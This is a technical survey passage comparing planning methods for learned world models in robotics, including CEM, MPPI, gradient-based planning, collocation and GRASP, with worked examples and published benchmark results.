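Much of that time goes into generating a value for every joint of the robot at every step. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shortens the sequences by representing movements as learned codes. Its Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP) compresses recorded runs into codes from a list of 512, each standing for three steps of movement. A decoder turns the current state and a series of codes into predicted states, actions and rewards. A 15-step plan therefore needs five codes, however many joints the robot has. TAP keeps 64 partial plans and samples four continuations for each.

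Its score combines return and likelihood:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^T \hat R_T + \alpha \ln \min\big(p(c_1,\dots,c_M),\, \beta^M\big).$$

The first two terms are the predicted rewards and the reward-to-go at the last step $T$. In the third, $p$ is the probability that the recorded policy would produce the codes $c_1$ to $c_M$, $\beta$ sets a threshold, and $\alpha$ is larger than any possible return. All plans above the threshold get the same third term, so they are ranked by return alone. A plan whose probability is 2.7 times lower than the threshold loses $\alpha$ points, which no return can make up for. With $\beta$ = 0.05 and five codes, the threshold is about 3 in 10 million. This is lenient, but still far above the 3 in 100 trillion that each sequence of codes would have if all were equally likely.

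Both parts of the score are necessary. Performance fell by 30% when Jiang and colleagues set the threshold $\beta$ so low that return dominated, and by 20% when they set it so high that likelihood dominated. Between 0.002 and 0.1, the value of $\beta$ made little difference.

TAP needed at most 0.05 seconds per decision, while the Trajectory Transformer took 1.5 seconds for a one-legged hopper and 32 seconds for a robot hand with 24 joints. The two performed equally well on walking tasks, but on tasks with the hand, TAP scored an average of 51.9 and the Trajectory Transformer 20.1. TAP can't easily predict the result of an arbitrary series of joint commands, because it represents only the movements in its vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it can handle tasks where the outcome depends on chance.

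*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) combines beam search with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in small steps. The diffusion model first generates complete action sequences. At each step of the beam search, the planner fixes one more action in every sequence it has kept and makes several copies of each sequence. It then adds some noise to the remaining actions and uses the diffusion model to denoise them, so the copies share a beginning but have different, plausible endings. The planner rolls them out through the world model and keeps the best.

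With 32 candidates, this method solved 99% of PushT trials from camera images. CEM solved 33% with the same world model and value function. The comparison may favour the new method somewhat, because the world model learned from data that method collected, and CEM may propose quite different actions. On a two-legged walking task, replacing the stepwise search with choosing the best of a single batch from the diffusion model lowered the score from 5,546 to 3,177.

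### When a wider beam makes the result worse

A wider beam usually finds a sequence with a higher score, but this only helps if higher-scoring sequences are better. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this in machine translation, where beam search looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. They wrote an exact search that always finds it. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the exact search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

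The results below are for 2,169 English sentences that a model translated into German. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. If a model gives each of ten words a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability just below one in a thousand, so an empty translation with a probability of one in a thousand ranks higher. A narrow beam rarely returns the empty translation, because ending the sentence immediately is less probable than other first steps. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, also shows that quality peaks at a beam width of 10 and then falls as the translations become too short.

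Dividing the score by the number of words corrects the length of the translations but only partly solves the problem. On a subset of easier sentences, exact search with this correction reached 36.4 BLEU, while beam search with a width of 10 and no correction reached 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the translation model needed some search errors to work well.

Stepwise search in language models carries a similar risk. To solve a mathematics problem, a language model can propose several next steps for each partial solution. A *verifier*, a second network trained to judge whether a partial solution is on the right track, scores them, and the search continues from the best few. The verifier acts as a value function, and its errors limit how much search is useful. Suppose half of the proposed steps are right, but one in a hundred is wrong and still scores higher than any right one. Four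 proposals include a right step 94% of the time and a misleading one 4% of the time. With 64 proposals, a right step is practically certain, but a misleading one appears 47% of the time. As with the number of simulations in MCTS, it helps to plot the share of correct final answers, rather than the verifier's score, against the number of proposals.

Beam width mattered less in the diffusion planner. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* varied the width on a running task while keeping the total number of candidates at 32. Widening the beam from 2 to 4 lowered the score from 13,944 to 11,819 with a single beam, but only from 13,830 to 13,587 with two parallel beams. Since the total was fixed, a wider beam also meant fewer variants of each sequence, so this experiment doesn't show what more search would do.

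### The cross-entropy method

CEM keeps a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in the plan and repeats this cycle:

1. Draw $N$ action sequences $A^{(1)},\dots,A^{(N)}$ from the normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation.
2. Roll each one out through the world model and compute its cost.
3. Take the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost, the *elites*, and refit the distribution to them:

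$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} A^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} \big(A^{(i)} - \mu\big)^2.$$

After the last round, the planner usually returns the mean.

Suppose the plan is a single number $a$, the distance in centimetres to push the block, and the goal is 3 centimetres away. The cost is $(a-3)^2$. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, draws six samples per round and keeps two.

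| Round | Samples | Elites | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6, −1.1, −0.3, 0.8, 2.0, 3.4 | 2.0, 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.8, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.2, 3.9 | 2.9, 3.2 | 3.05 | 0.15 |

Twelve evaluations bring the mean to within half a millimetre of the goal.

The narrowing that makes this fast can also stop the search too early. If the goal had been 5 centimetres away, the same samples would have given the same elites in round 1. In round 2, the elites would have been 3.2 and 3.9, with a mean of 3.55 and a standard deviation of 0.35. If each later round again halved both the step and the spread, the mean would never get past 4.4. Using more samples, more elites or a wider initial spread reduces this problem.

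Returning the mean can produce a bad plan when there are two good ones. If half the elite sequences go left around the block and half go right, their average goes straight into it. The single best sample avoids this averaging, but its score may be due more to a model error than to good actions. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie et al., 2026) compared CEM with a sampling planner that executes its single best candidate, both holding each sampled action for five steps. On PushT, 35.4% of the second planner's five-step movements went beyond anything in the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM.

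CEM can also search learned latent actions. *CLAW* (2026) replaces each sampled latent action with its nearest neighbour from a reference set before passing it to the world model, so that the search can't use vectors the model wasn't trained on.

### MPPI

MPPI also samples sequences from a normal distribution, but it replaces the division into elites and the rest with a weighted average:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(J_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(J_j/\lambda)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_i w_i A^{(i)}.$$

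$J_i$ is the predicted return of sequence $i$, or its cost with the sign reversed. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best sequences. With the six samples from round 1 above and $\lambda$ = 1, the sample at 3.4 gets 69% of the weight and the one at 2.0 gets 30%, so the new mean is 2.96. With $\lambda$ = 10, the poor samples also get significant weight, and the mean is 1.70. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the mean approaches the best sample, 3.4. The temperature has to suit the scale of the scores, because a value that works for costs between 0 and 1 gives nearly all the weight to the best sample if the costs run into the thousands.

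Published comparisons of CEM and MPPI don't show that either is better in general. Huang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026), in *LeFlow*, ran both with replanning on the same trained world model, LeWM. CEM succeeded more often on all four tasks, including moving between two rooms (82% against 71%) and moving a cube with a robot arm (73% against 49%). Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested both on LeWM without replanning. MPPI's final plan solved 172 of 200 two-room problems and CEM's solved 153, while on the cube task they were nearly level at 126 and 127. Such large differences between studies suggest that the settings matter at least as much as the choice of method.

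### The planners in DINO-WM, LeWM and TD-MPC2

DINO-WM and LeWM are world models for reaching a goal given as an image. DINO-WM uses the pretrained image encoder DINOv2, kept fixed, and predicts a separate feature vector for each image patch. LeWM trains its encoder together with the predictor, using a penalty that prevents collapse, and represents the whole image in one compact vector. Both models usually plan with CEM.

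Each prediction covers a block of five actions, so a plan of five predictions covers 25 environment steps. CEM draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps 30 elites. Each plan therefore takes 9,000 rollouts and 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 model calls. Yin and colleagues report that, as an exception, DINO-WM's released planner runs only 10 rounds on two navigation tasks, which takes 15,000 calls. Tian and colleagues found that more rounds are not always better, because success on some tasks peaks early and then falls.

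TD-MPC2 is a reinforcement learning system with an encoder, a world model in latent space, a reward predictor, a policy prior and five value networks (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026, *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*). The policy prior supplies part of each batch of action sequences that the planner evaluates. The planner is a mixture of MPPI and CEM, because it takes a weighted average of only the best sequences. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, calculate that each decision takes 512 sequences × 6 rounds × 3 steps = 9,216 model calls.

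| | DINO-WM and LeWM | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a goal image | Collect rewards |
| Method | CEM | MPPI with elites and a policy prior |
| Score | Distance of the last predicted state from the goal | Predicted rewards plus final value |
| Horizon | 5 predictions, 25 actions | 3 predictions, 3 actions |
| Sequences per round | 300 | 512 |
| Rounds | 30 | 6 |
| Model calls per plan | 45,000 | 9,216 |

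The total number of model calls is a poor guide to the waiting time. A graphics processor can evaluate all the sequences in a round together, but the rounds and the steps of a rollout have to run one after another. TD-MPC2 needs 18 batches in a row, and DINO-WM needs 150. When Goh and colleagues cut TD-MPC2's sequences from 512 to 64, planning time on a set of simulated bodies fell only from 27.3 to 26.9 milliseconds, while the average score fell from 820 to 639. On a set of robot-arm tasks, however, success was 85% with 64 sequences and 84% with 512.

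Papers that use these planners also differ in how much of a plan they execute before replanning. *DWM* (2026) replans after every action, while *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of CEM planner but executes all 25 actions before replanning. A success rate for "LeWM with CEM" is therefore hard to interpret without the replanning schedule.

### Warm starts

After executing the first action of a plan, an MPC planner can reuse the rest. TD-MPC2 shifts its mean action sequence forward by one position. If the last plan was to move by 4, 3 and 1, the next search starts from 3 and 1, and only the last position needs a new starting value. The search can then improve a plan that is already reasonable. This *warm start* is probably one reason why TD-MPC2 needs only 6 rounds, along with its short horizon and the action sequences it samples from its policy.

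A warm start helps only while the old plan still fits the situation. If someone moves the block, the remaining actions may be wrong, and a search that starts close to them with a small standard deviation may not find better ones. Spieler and Behnke mix each remaining action with the policy's current output, which gives the search some up-to-date information. In TD-MPC2, the fresh policy samples in each batch serve a similar purpose.

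### The choice of horizon

A longer horizon lets the planner predict more of the consequences itself, but it increases the prediction error, the computation and the number of values to search. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* trained a separate system for each of six horizons between 1 and 16. Scores rose up to a horizon of 4 on both a running task and a task where a robot arm slides a puck to a target. Beyond 4, they levelled off on the sliding task and fell on the running task, where the feet keep hitting the ground and the dynamics are hard to predict.

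A value function shortens the horizon a planner needs. In the same paper, CEM solved 16% of PushT trials when planning 20 steps ahead without a value function, and 33% when planning 8 steps ahead with one. On the running task, adding a value function and cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 4 raised CEM's score from 651 to 7,293. DINO-WM and LeWM have no value function, so their plans need to get close to the goal within the horizon. They use 25 steps, compared with 3 for TD-MPC2.

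A longer horizon also makes the robot wait longer for each action. In that paper's measurements, TD-MPC2 took 17 milliseconds per action with a horizon of 3 and 36 milliseconds with a horizon of 8.

### Why more action dimensions need more search

The number of values a sampling planner must find is the horizon times the number of action dimensions. DINO-WM's plan for PushT has 25 two-dimensional actions, or 50 values. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, but for a body with 39 controls it must find 117 values.

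A random sample is very unlikely to get all of these values right. Suppose each value has to fall within half a standard deviation of the current mean. With one value, about 115 of 300 samples qualify. With ten, it takes about 50 rounds of 300 samples to find one that qualifies. With 50, no realistic number of samples would be enough. Spieler and Behnke describe this growth of the search space as exponential.

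CEM reduces this problem by improving a little in each round, but each value still improves more slowly as the number of values grows. Suppose the cost is the sum of $d$ equally important values. If CEM keeps 30 elites out of 300 samples, the elites of a one-value plan average about 1.75 standard deviations better than the mean. In a plan with $d$ values, CEM selects on the total, so each value moves by only $1.75/\sqrt d$ standard deviations on average, which is 0.55 for ten values and 0.25 for fifty.

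Yin and colleagues found that many of the 50 values in a DINO-WM plan contribute little to the search. The planner samples the five actions in each block independently, so they largely cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the block average has a standard deviation of only 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data, where neighbouring actions are similar. The planner therefore rarely tries the sustained movements that the model learned from. Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per block and held it for all five steps, which reduces the plan to 10 values. Across three world models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the same number of model calls.

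This gain depended on the search covering large enough movements as well as on the smaller number of values. In a repeat of the test on one of the models, DDP-WM, with the starting standard deviation lowered to 0.45, the 10-value search failed in 44 of 450 episodes, compared with 36 for the original 50-value search and 18 for the 10-value search with a standard deviation of 1. Moving smoothly from one sampled action to the next worked about as well as repeating each action exactly.

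Another remedy is *coloured noise*, random values that change slowly from one step to the next. Yin and colleagues tested it on JEPA-WMs, a third world model, with 96 episodes per task. Coloured noise raised CEM's successes from 83 to 94 in a maze but lowered them from 62 to 53 on PushT and from 72 to 66 on a task with a wall. Holding each action for a whole block gave 93, 75 and 87 successes on the same three tasks, respectively.

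Even with these changes, the planner still has to use the scores of random samples to infer which way to move each value, whereas a gradient gives the direction for every value at once.

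## Gradient descent on the actions

A world model is a neural network, so the software that trained it can compute how its output would change if any of its inputs changed slightly. Training uses derivatives of the same kind to adjust the network's weights. A gradient planner keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the actions. The actions have to be continuous so that the planner can change them by small amounts, which isn't possible with chess moves.

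### The algorithm

Agrawal and colleagues plan with DINO-WM as follows:

1. Guess. Draw $H$ actions from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Roll out. Run the model along these actions to get the predicted final state $\hat z_H$.
3. Measure. Compute the squared distance from the goal, $L = \lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$.
4. Backpropagate. Apply the chain rule backwards through the rollout, from the last prediction to the first, to get the derivative of $L$ with respect to every action.
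5. Update. Move every action a little in the direction that lowers $L$, then return to step 2.

With a step size of $\eta$, the update is

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}.$$

Suppose the pusher starts at 0, the goal is 3 centimetres away, the plan has two moves, and the model is $s' = s + a$. If both actions start at 0, the plan ends at 0 and $L$ is 9. The derivative for each action is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6. With $\eta$ = 0.1, both actions become 0.6 and the plan ends at 1.2. The next derivative is −3.6, both actions become 0.96, and the plan ends at 1.92. Each update removes 40% of the remaining distance, so after ten updates the plan ends about 0.2 millimetres from the goal.

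Agrawal and colleagues use Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each action separately. They update a plan of five predictions 100 times, which takes 500 model calls and a backward pass through each, compared with 45,000 calls for CEM with the same model.

### Why long horizons are hard

The chain rule multiplies the model's derivatives at every step of the rollout. To see the effect, take a model with one state variable, $s' = ks + a$. After 50 actions, the state is

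$$s_{50} = k^{50}s_0 + k^{49}a_0 + k^{48}a_1 + \dots + k\,a_{48} + a_{49}.$$

The derivative of the final state with respect to the first action is therefore $k^{49}$, and with respect to the last action it is always 1. The largest step size at which gradient descent converges is one divided by the sum of the 50 squared derivatives.

| $k$ | Derivative for the first action | Largest stable step size |
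|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 107 | 0.000015 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.19 |

With $k$ = 1.1, a change of 0.01 in the first action moves the end of the plan by more than 1, so the planner has to take tiny steps. With $k$ = 0.9, the first action has almost no effect on the loss, and about 88% of each correction comes from the last ten actions. The planner will therefore hardly change an early action, even if that is where the plan goes wrong.

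A real latent state has many features, and some grow along the rollout while others shrink. Suppose one feature has $k$ = 1.1, another has $k$ = 0.9, and each has its own action. In a plan of 50 steps, a step size that suits the growing feature needs about 8,600 updates to halve the error in the shrinking one. This number depends on a ratio called the *condition number*, which is about 12,500 for this plan and only 2.2 for a plan of five steps. Adam would solve this example by scaling the two actions separately, but it can't do so when the same action affects both growing and shrinking features.

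### Local minima and necessary detours

Even with well-behaved derivatives, gradient descent stops at any plan that no small change can improve. Suppose a wall stands 1 metre to the right of a robot, the goal is 1 metre behind the wall, and the only door is 3 metres along the wall. Gradient descent finds a plan that ends at the wall, 1 metre from the goal. A route through the door would reach the goal, but moving the end of the plan towards the door would raise the distance to about 3.2 metres before it could fall, so gradient descent stays at the wall.

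*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in a successful run, where the distance from the goal rises before it falls. The loss can also be flat. If a plan for PushT never touches the block, small changes to the actions don't move the block, so the gradient contains no information about how to push it.

A common remedy is to start from many random guesses and keep the best result. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with H-JEPA, a hierarchy of three world models whose upper levels choose intermediate goals for the lower ones. In each of 50 tasks, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze. The planner started from 100 guesses at the lowest level and updated each one up to 90 times. Three runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, and 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run.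 The model evidently allowed good plans for most tasks, but starting from 500 guesses instead of 100 still gave an average success rate of only 70%.

### Early results

Spieler and Behnke trace gradient descent on the actions back to 1960, long before learned world models. To their knowledge, their Dream-MPC is the first gradient-based MPC with a learned model to outperform its gradient-free equivalent. Most results between 2020 and 2023 were weaker or mixed, and several researchers combined gradients with sampling. According to *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026), GradCEM (2020) updated all of CEM's samples by gradient descent before choosing the elites, while CEM-GD (2021) drew one batch and refined only its best sequence.

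*Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) tested gradient descent alone. It took PlaNet, which learns a world model from images and plans with CEM, and replaced CEM with gradient descent during both training and testing. After 100,000 steps of experience, the gradient version had a higher average score on four of five simulated tasks. The difference was large for a two-jointed arm (663 against 82) but small for a walking robot (237 against 221), and the results varied a lot between runs. On the fifth task, balancing a pole on a cart, CEM scored 563 and gradient descent 470. According to the paper, the main weakness is local minima, and a trained policy should eventually overtake the planner, given enough data.

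### The gap between predicted and true cost

A gradient planner can lower the predicted distance without bringing the robot any closer to the goal. Agrawal and colleagues measure this with the *model-simulator gap*,

$$\Delta = L_{\text{env}} - L_{\text{model}}.$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the squared distance that the model predicts for a plan. $L_{\text{env}}$ is the squared distance after the simulator executes the same plan and the encoder processes the resulting image. If $L_{\text{model}}$ is 2 and $L_{\text{env}}$ is 10, the gap is 8.

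Agrawal and colleagues tracked the predicted and true costs of plans on 50 problems in PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze. Gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, so the gap between them grew with every round of updates. CEM had practically no gap with the same model, although Tian and colleagues found adversarial plans from CEM and MPPI on other models and tasks.

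Liu and colleagues measured when the updates stop helping. Starting from 720 saved situations in the four-legged robot's maze, they executed the plans that gradient descent had reached after different numbers of updates. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 updates, and was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout, and the gap between predicted and true error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

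If $\epsilon(a)$ is the amount by which the model underestimates the cost of a plan, the direction of each update has two parts:

$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \epsilon.$$

The planner moves partly towards better plans and partly towards plans whose value the model overestimates. The model's error misdirects the planner through its slope, not its size. An error of 10 that is the same for every plan has no slope, so it does no harm. An error of $0.1\sin(100a)$ never exceeds 0.1, but its slope reaches 10, which is steeper than anything in the two-move example above.

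This also affects the choice between finished plans. In another test, Liu and colleagues used the model to choose among eight candidates and executed all eight to see which was best. When the candidates were action sequences from the training data, the model picked the best one 27% of the time, about twice the rate of chance. When they were sequences that gradient descent had already optimised, the model picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance. This is probably why 500 starting guesses worked no better than 100.

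### Two ways to retrain the model

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. Gradient descent may lead the model into states that its training data didn't cover, or the loss may be so uneven that the search gets stuck at poor solutions. They test a retraining method for each.

*Online world modelling* adds the missing data. It takes the start and end of a recorded run, plans between them by gradient descent, executes the plan in the simulator, and trains the model on the resulting trajectory. It adapts DAgger, a method that retrains a policy on the situations its own choices lead to. Its main drawback is that it needs a simulator during training.

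*Adversarial world modelling* aims to make the loss smoother. It trains the model on small changes to its inputs that make its predictions as bad as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and no entry of $\delta_z$ or $\delta_a$ may exceed a set limit. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the method uses one approximate step. It starts from a random change, computes which direction increases the prediction error, moves each entry by 1.25 times the limit in that direction, and cuts off anything beyond the limit. If the limit is 0.02 and an entry starts at 0.01, it moves to 0.035 and ends at 0.02. The target remains the recorded next state, so the model learns that tiny changes to its input should make little difference to the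 outcome. This takes about twice as many backward passes as ordinary training and needs no simulator.

The table gives the success rate in percent for the first four tasks. For rope and granular material, it gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the result matches the goal.

| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, online retraining | Gradients, adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
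|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 17.7 | not tested | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Granular | 74.1 | not tested | 78.7 | 80.3 |

In Wall, a point has to pass through a door into another room, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target. With adversarial retraining, gradient descent matched or beat CEM on five of the six tasks in about a tenth of the time. Each success rate comes from 50 trials, so the lead over CEM on PointMaze is only three successes, 49 to 46. Retraining improved gradient descent much more clearly, from 34 successes to 49 on PointMaze and from 21 to 38 on Reacher. CEM used the original model throughout and might also have benefited from the retrained one.

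Adversarial retraining also improved gradient planning with LeWM, which has a different kind of encoder. The success rate rose from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

### Smoothness and data coverage

Missing data was probably not the main cause of the failures. Online world modelling trains on the plans that gradient descent produces, but it didn't change results on PushT or Wall, and it didn't shrink the model-simulator gap on PointMaze. In plots of the loss on PushT, adversarial retraining removed many of the local minima and widened the region around the good plan, while online retraining left the surface about as uneven as before.

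One reason may be that a corrected run gives the model the right outcome for only one sequence of actions. Gradient descent also needs the right slope around that sequence, and the slope depends on the outcomes of many nearby sequences.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data and computation alone won't make gradient planning viable, but their experiments don't quite establish this. Online retraining raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88%, so data coverage seems to matter on at least some tasks. Online and adversarial retraining also received different amounts of training. On PushT, online retraining used 6,000 runs, while adversarial retraining used the whole dataset of nearly 20,000. On Wall, both used all 1,920 runs, but adversarial retraining went through them twice.

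Adversarial retraining changes more than the smoothness, because the altered states also serve as new training data. In tests on the Wall task, varying the size of the alterations, even down to zero, made no consistent difference as long as those to the latent state stayed small. Some of the gain on that task may therefore come from the extra training.

### Straightening the latent space

A model can also become easier to plan with if its encoder arranges the latent states differently. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, train the encoder so that the latent states of a recorded run lie on a nearly straight path. For three consecutive states, they add the penalty

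$$1 - \cos\big(z_{t+1} - z_t,\; z_{t+2} - z_{t+1}\big)$$

to the prediction error. The penalty is 0 if the path continues in the same direction and 1 if it turns at a right angle.

They prove that this helps when the model is linear, $z' = Az + Ba$. If $A$ differs from the identity matrix by at most $\varepsilon$, and there are as many action values as latent features, the condition number is at most

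$$\kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(H-1)},$$

where $\kappa(B)$ measures how unevenly the actions affect the features. In the example with two features, changing the growth factors from 1.1 and 0.9 to 1.01 and 0.99 lowers the condition number for 50 steps from about 12,500 to 2.7. Real world models are not linear, so the proof only explains why straightening might work.

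In a U-shaped maze, gradient descent without replanning succeeded in 35% of trials with DINO-WM's original features. A small trainable network on top of these features raised this to 44%, and adding the straightening penalty raised it to 94%. On PushT with replanning, an encoder trained from scratch reached 71% without the penalty and 91% with it. An encoder that compressed the whole image into a single vector reached only 11% on PushT without the penalty and 9% with it.

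Straightening also makes some detours easier to find. With the original features, two points on opposite sides of a wall could look close together. After straightening, the distance between two latent states roughly matched the number of steps between them, so moving around the wall reduced the distance to the goal. Goals 50 steps away remained difficult on PushT, where the best result with replanning was 36%.

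### Making the states variables too

In all the methods so far, the actions determine the states, because the planner computes each state from the one before. *Collocation* removes this dependence. As *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) explains, it treats both the latent states and the actions as variables and requires neighbouring states to agree with the model. LatCo, a planner from 2021, applies collocation to learned latent states. In its simplest form, the planner minimises

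$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

with $z_0$ fixed at the current state and $z_H$ at the goal. When the sum reaches zero, every step agrees with the model and the plan reaches the goal.

Collocation avoids the long chain of derivatives because each action affects only one prediction. It also lets the model evaluate all the steps in parallel. Psenka and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the largest curvature of the collocation loss stays below a fixed limit at any horizon. In the example with $k$ = 1.1, that limit is about 19, while the curvature for ordinary gradient descent at a horizon of 50 steps is about 131,000. The states may also pass through a wall during the search, as long as they end up on a possible route.

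With camera images, however, the states themselves become a weak point. DINO-WM represents an image by about 75,000 numbers, and Psenka and colleagues found that tiny changes to these numbers could make the model predict almost anything. When they slightly altered latent states far from the goal along the gradient, the model predicted that the robot would reach the goal in one step without taking any action.

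### GRASP step by step

GRASP is Psenka and colleagues' attempt to keep the advantages of collocation without trusting these gradients. It works as follows:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image, and place the intermediate states on a straight line between them, with some random noise. Set all the actions to zero.
2. Run the model once from every state in parallel. Compare each prediction with the next state in the plan and with the goal.
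3. Adjust the actions by gradient descent, and move each state towards the prediction from the state before it.
4. Add random noise to the states, so that the search can leave a local minimum.
5. After every 100 rounds, do a full rollout from the current state, replace the intermediate states with the result, and make 25 ordinary gradient updates to the actions.

The loss in step 2 is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert f(\bar z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert f(\bar z_t, a_t) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2,$$

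where $\gamma$ here sets the weight of the goal term. The bar over $z_t$ means that the planner blocks the gradient there. It uses the state's value but never asks how the prediction would change if the state changed, so it can't find the deceptive alterations described above.

Blocking this gradient creates a new problem, because the goal then affects only the last action. In the two-move example, the start is 0, the goal is 3, the intermediate state is 1.5 and both actions are 0, so each step is off by 1.5. With full gradients, the two errors pull the intermediate state equally hard in opposite directions, so it stays where it is while both actions grow. With the gradient blocked, only the pull from the start remains, and the state moves back towards wherever the current actions lead. The second sum in the loss corrects this by rewarding every action for moving towards the goal.

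The correction makes the planner greedy. Psenka and colleagues note that with a linear model, the search settles on plans that head straight for the goal. Any detours must come from the noise and the nonlinearity of real models.

They also prove that changing the loss can't avoid the problem. If the minima of a differentiable loss are exactly the plans consistent with the model, its gradient must account for how the model's predictions change with the state. The proof uses a plan with two actions and one free state in the middle. If the gradient leaves out the effect of that state on the second prediction, the loss can't depend on the second prediction. The loss would then have the same minima for two models that predict the same first step but differ in which middle state leads to the goal, even though different plans work in each.

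Another step therefore has to ensure that the plan is consistent, and in GRASP the periodic rollout does this. Without it, success on PushT with 40 actions fell from 59.0% to 1.6%. Letting the state gradients through lowered success to 46.6%. Removing the noise lowered it only to 54.8%, which could be chance if these tests had 500 trials each, like the main ones.

### Success by horizon on PushT

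Psenka and colleagues compared the planners on PushT without replanning, with 500 trials per setting. Each cell gives the success rate and the median time of the successful trials.

| Actions in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 15.0%, 598 s | 59.0%, 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 4.2%, 1,115 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 2.0%, 232 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
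| 70 | 7.8%, 156 s | 12.0%, 103 s | 0% | 16.0%, 80 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 6.4%, 161 s | 0% | 10.4%, 59 s |

Psenka and colleagues state that these figures measure success under the learned world model. A plan that exploits an error in the model can therefore count as a success, and the table does not show how often a robot would succeed. This matters for the comparison with CEM because, on PointMaze, gradient descent produced plans with a large model-simulator gap and CEM did not. GRASP blocks the gradients through the states but still uses the gradients through the actions, and Liu and colleagues' planner exploited its model by changing only the actions.

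For plans of up to 30 actions, CEM succeeded at least as often as GRASP. On PushT with 20 actions, CEM succeeded in 96.0% of trials and GRASP in 89.2%. With 30 actions, their success rates were 76.0% and 75.2%, but CEM took 24 seconds and GRASP took 9.

*GRASP*, a conference presentation of the same work by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, adds results for other world models. With LeWM and 75-action plans, GRASP succeeded in 70% of Reacher trials, compared with 42% for gradient descent and 38% for CEM. On PushT, a version of GRASP that uses CEM instead of gradient descent for the periodic rollouts reached 46%, compared with 26% for gradient descent and 22% for CEM. The presentation doesn't specify whether a simulator checked these plans.

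### When to prefer gradients to sampling

Cai and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a planner may return a bad plan. In a *search error*, the model would have scored a better plan higher, but the search did not find that plan. In a *ranking error*, the model gives a higher score to the plan that is worse in reality. Gradients can reduce only search errors, so they are most useful when sampling has trouble finding plans that the model scores highly.

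Gradients help mainly when a plan has many values to search. Cai and colleagues compared two planners on 52 trained TD-MPC2 models, giving both the same compute budget and counting a rollout as one unit and a gradient as three. One planner was CEM with 248 sequences in each of four rounds, and the other drew 192 sequences per round and improved copies of the best eight with two gradient updates each. On ten models for which an earlier test had predicted a large improvement, gradients raised the score by an average of 67.8 points, on tasks where scores approach 1,000. Nine of these ten models controlled a simulated humanoid or dog, whose plans have 63 and 114 values respectively. On the other 42 models, the average gain was 0.2 points, and some scores fell.

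The predicted improvement is an unreliable guide to the real gain. The correlation between them was 0.82 among the first 28 models but 0.16 among 24 new ones.

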